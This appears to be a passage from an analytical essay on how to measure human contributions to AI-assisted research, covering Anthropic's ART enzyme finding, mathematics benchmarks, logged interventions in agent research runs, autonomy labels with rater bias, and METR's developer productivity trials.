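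Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports Anthropic's account of how people and agents divided the work. People wrote the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments. About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed short repeating pieces of DNA next to two genes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The function of the enzyme system, which Anthropic calls ART, is still unknown, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

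The agents ran for about 20,000 agent-hours, against what may have been a few hours of human instruction. But Anthropic also says it had to build its own laboratory and a team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. That work belongs in $B$, and so far $N$ is small. Part of the work also went into the model's weights, and a log of this one search wouldn't record that part. Earlier research contributed too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that previous studies had already identified the underlying enzyme, and that Anthropic claims Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and a second protein as parts of a larger system.

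Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had been partly guided by his team's work. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* reports that he told the *New York Times* his team had studied ART for four years without yet publishing, had used Anthropic's models regularly for the last three, and had given them important findings about the enzyme. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* story, reports his view that the new finding matched his team's.

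Anthropic replied that it knows of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude was not trained on users' input, and that its biology team can't see users' records. If that is right, the Copenhagen work did not contribute. The match is weak evidence of a leak, because anyone who searches the right DNA sequences could find a system that exists in nature. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

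If the findings did reach the model, though, the human contribution would include up to four years of a research group's work, and the project's log would still show only the initial instructions and the experiments. Swapping in an older Claude model wouldn't settle whether they did, because the conversations may go back three years and a model from before then would probably fail for other reasons. An outside auditor with access to the training data could test this more directly by searching for the team's material.

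### Human roles in AI mathematics

In mathematics, a computer can do some of the checking, so people's remaining jobs are easier to list. In Epoch's Erdős benchmark, a mathematician chose the conjectures and Lean checked the proofs. Google DeepMind's run used 700 Erdős problems straight from Bloom's catalogue, but experts had to grade what the AI checker let through.

Those experts graded about 15 candidates for each correct answer to the intended question, and 40 for each correct answer that seemed new. If grading took an hour per candidate, each seemingly new answer took 40 hours of checking, even though the agent worked alone. One referee might spend a few hours on a human author's paper.

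Setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve takes at most a few hours, and about a fifth of the problems in the original paper led to an improved construction. At that rate, people would spend perhaps 10 to 15 hours preparing five problems for each improvement, before any checking.

OpenAI describes the human role in its 722 manuscripts as a single prompt for nearly every paper. That description covers only prompting and intervening, not who posed the problems or how many hours people spent checking and correcting the results that had no Lean proof.

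### Three interventions in two research projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) documents every human intervention while agents attempted real research. The agents were given the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data that differ from what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw for six days, with $3,000 of API credit and extra money for GPUs.

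The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets and graded the agents' papers. During the runs, people stepped in three times:

- They fixed a bug in OpenClaw that affected Anthropic's reasoning models.
- They extended the deadline by 24 hours after the agents had submitted drafts that they themselves rated below the standard for acceptance.
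- They asked for a rewrite because the papers were very hard to understand.

The agents did the rest of the engineering alone, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashing GPU machines. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised poorly motivated experiments and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

This log is more useful to a reader than a total of hours. None of the three interventions supplied a research idea, so the ideas in the papers, and their faults, came from the system. The extra day also made little difference. One agent spent part of it on a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed.

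Some human help came earlier, in the instructions. In pilot runs, the agents settled on an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a sub-agent judged the exploration sufficient. One agent still settled on its method after five hours. A count of interventions in the final runs leaves out this instruction, which would have mattered a lot if it had worked.

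Descriptions of human help in AI-written papers can be imprecise. Kirgis and colleagues discuss a paper by Zochi, an AI system whose work was accepted at a major language-processing conference. In the text of their study, they limit human involvement to manuscript preparation, but their summary table also lists internal review and the rebuttal to reviewers. The table's description leaves much more room for people to have improved the paper.

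### Counting interventions

An intervention is a human action during a run that changes what the system does next. Unlike hours, interventions can be counted automatically from transcripts, though someone must decide what qualifies. Approving a command, answering a question and explaining the key idea could each count as one.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge its researchers' agent sessions from January to July 2026. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated 4–8 hours involved at least one intervention. The agent may have finished these tasks much faster. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and didn't define "intervention."

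OpenAI's figure is the share of tasks that "involved" help, though it is often read as the share that needed it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 60% of these tasks succeeded and that half of those successes involved an intervention. Then 30% of all tasks succeeded without one. If interventions never did harm, the success rate without any help would have been between 30% and 60%, because some of the helped tasks would have succeeded anyway. In Canale and Soulis's experiment, more than a quarter of failed runs succeeded when restarted with no changes.

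Longer tasks also give people more chances to step in. If interventions arrive at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour of task length, the chance that a task of $T$ hours has none is

$$e^{-\lambda T}.$$

If half of six-hour tasks have no human interventions, and interventions occur at a constant rate, that rate is about one every nine hours. The agent would then complete 89% of one-hour tasks without an intervention, but only 1% of 40-hour tasks. A claim that an agent works without help is therefore incomplete without the task length. The constant rate is a simplification, and OpenAI reports that more complex tasks need more steering.

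### Autonomy levels and who judges them

Companies also use labels to describe human involvement. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". For a separate report on the use of Claude across the economy, Anthropic (2026) used Claude to read anonymised transcripts and rate how much autonomy it was given.

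| Label | Meaning | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "research intern" | does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI, by its own measurements |
| OpenAI's "automated AI researcher" | sets its own questions and needs less human input | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's work "led" by Claude | Claude, and not a person, leads the work | Anthropic's own models |
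| Autonomy in Anthropic's economic report | how much freedom the user gave Claude | Claude, from transcripts |

The labels describe different things. An "intern" can receive frequent help and still meet OpenAI's definition, so the label can apply even though more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks involved an intervention. The autonomy a user gives a system differs from the autonomy it can handle, since a user can hand over a whole task and get back a useless result.

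"Led" is the hardest term to define. In the port of Bun, it could equally describe Claude, which wrote the code and ran around the clock, or Sumner, who chose the approach and changed the process whenever it went wrong. A rater has to pick one reading and apply it consistently.

Rating errors matter most when the true share is small. Let $t$ be the true share of work that the model leads, $q$ the share of that work the rater labels correctly, and $f$ the share of the remaining work that it labels as led by mistake. The reported share is

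$$tq + (1-t)f.$$

With $t = 10\%$, $q = 90\%$ and $f = 5\%$, the index is 13.5%. If a more generous rater raises $f$ to 15%, the index rises to 22.5% even though the work is the same. Anthropic's models could be accurate raters, but a company that switches to each new model as its rater can't tell this effect from real progress. It could keep one rater fixed and have people outside the company rate a random sample of the same work.

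### Whether people can judge the time AI saves

When nobody has kept a log, people estimate afterwards how much work AI saved them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR tested such estimates. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

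Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. But the measured times were 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

In a later post, METR (2025) called the developers' misjudgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown, which it suspected might not be true of developers in general. The misjudgement concerns a comparison with work that didn't happen, so it doesn't show that people forget how long they actually worked. Sumner's three hours of preparation are therefore more trustworthy than his estimate of three engineers for a year, which is the kind of comparison the developers got wrong. (His gain is so large that an error of 40 percentage points would hardly change it, but nobody has tested estimates for projects of that size.)

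METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new ones were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

METR considers even these results unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one finished none of their assigned no-AI tasks. These are probably the people and tasks that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off.

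METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The two can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple table would have covered. Without AI, the worker would not have spent the hours that the dashboard appears to save.

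METR examined seven people who had claimed a tenfold or greater increase in value on at least two questions. It could see the public output of two, and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial.
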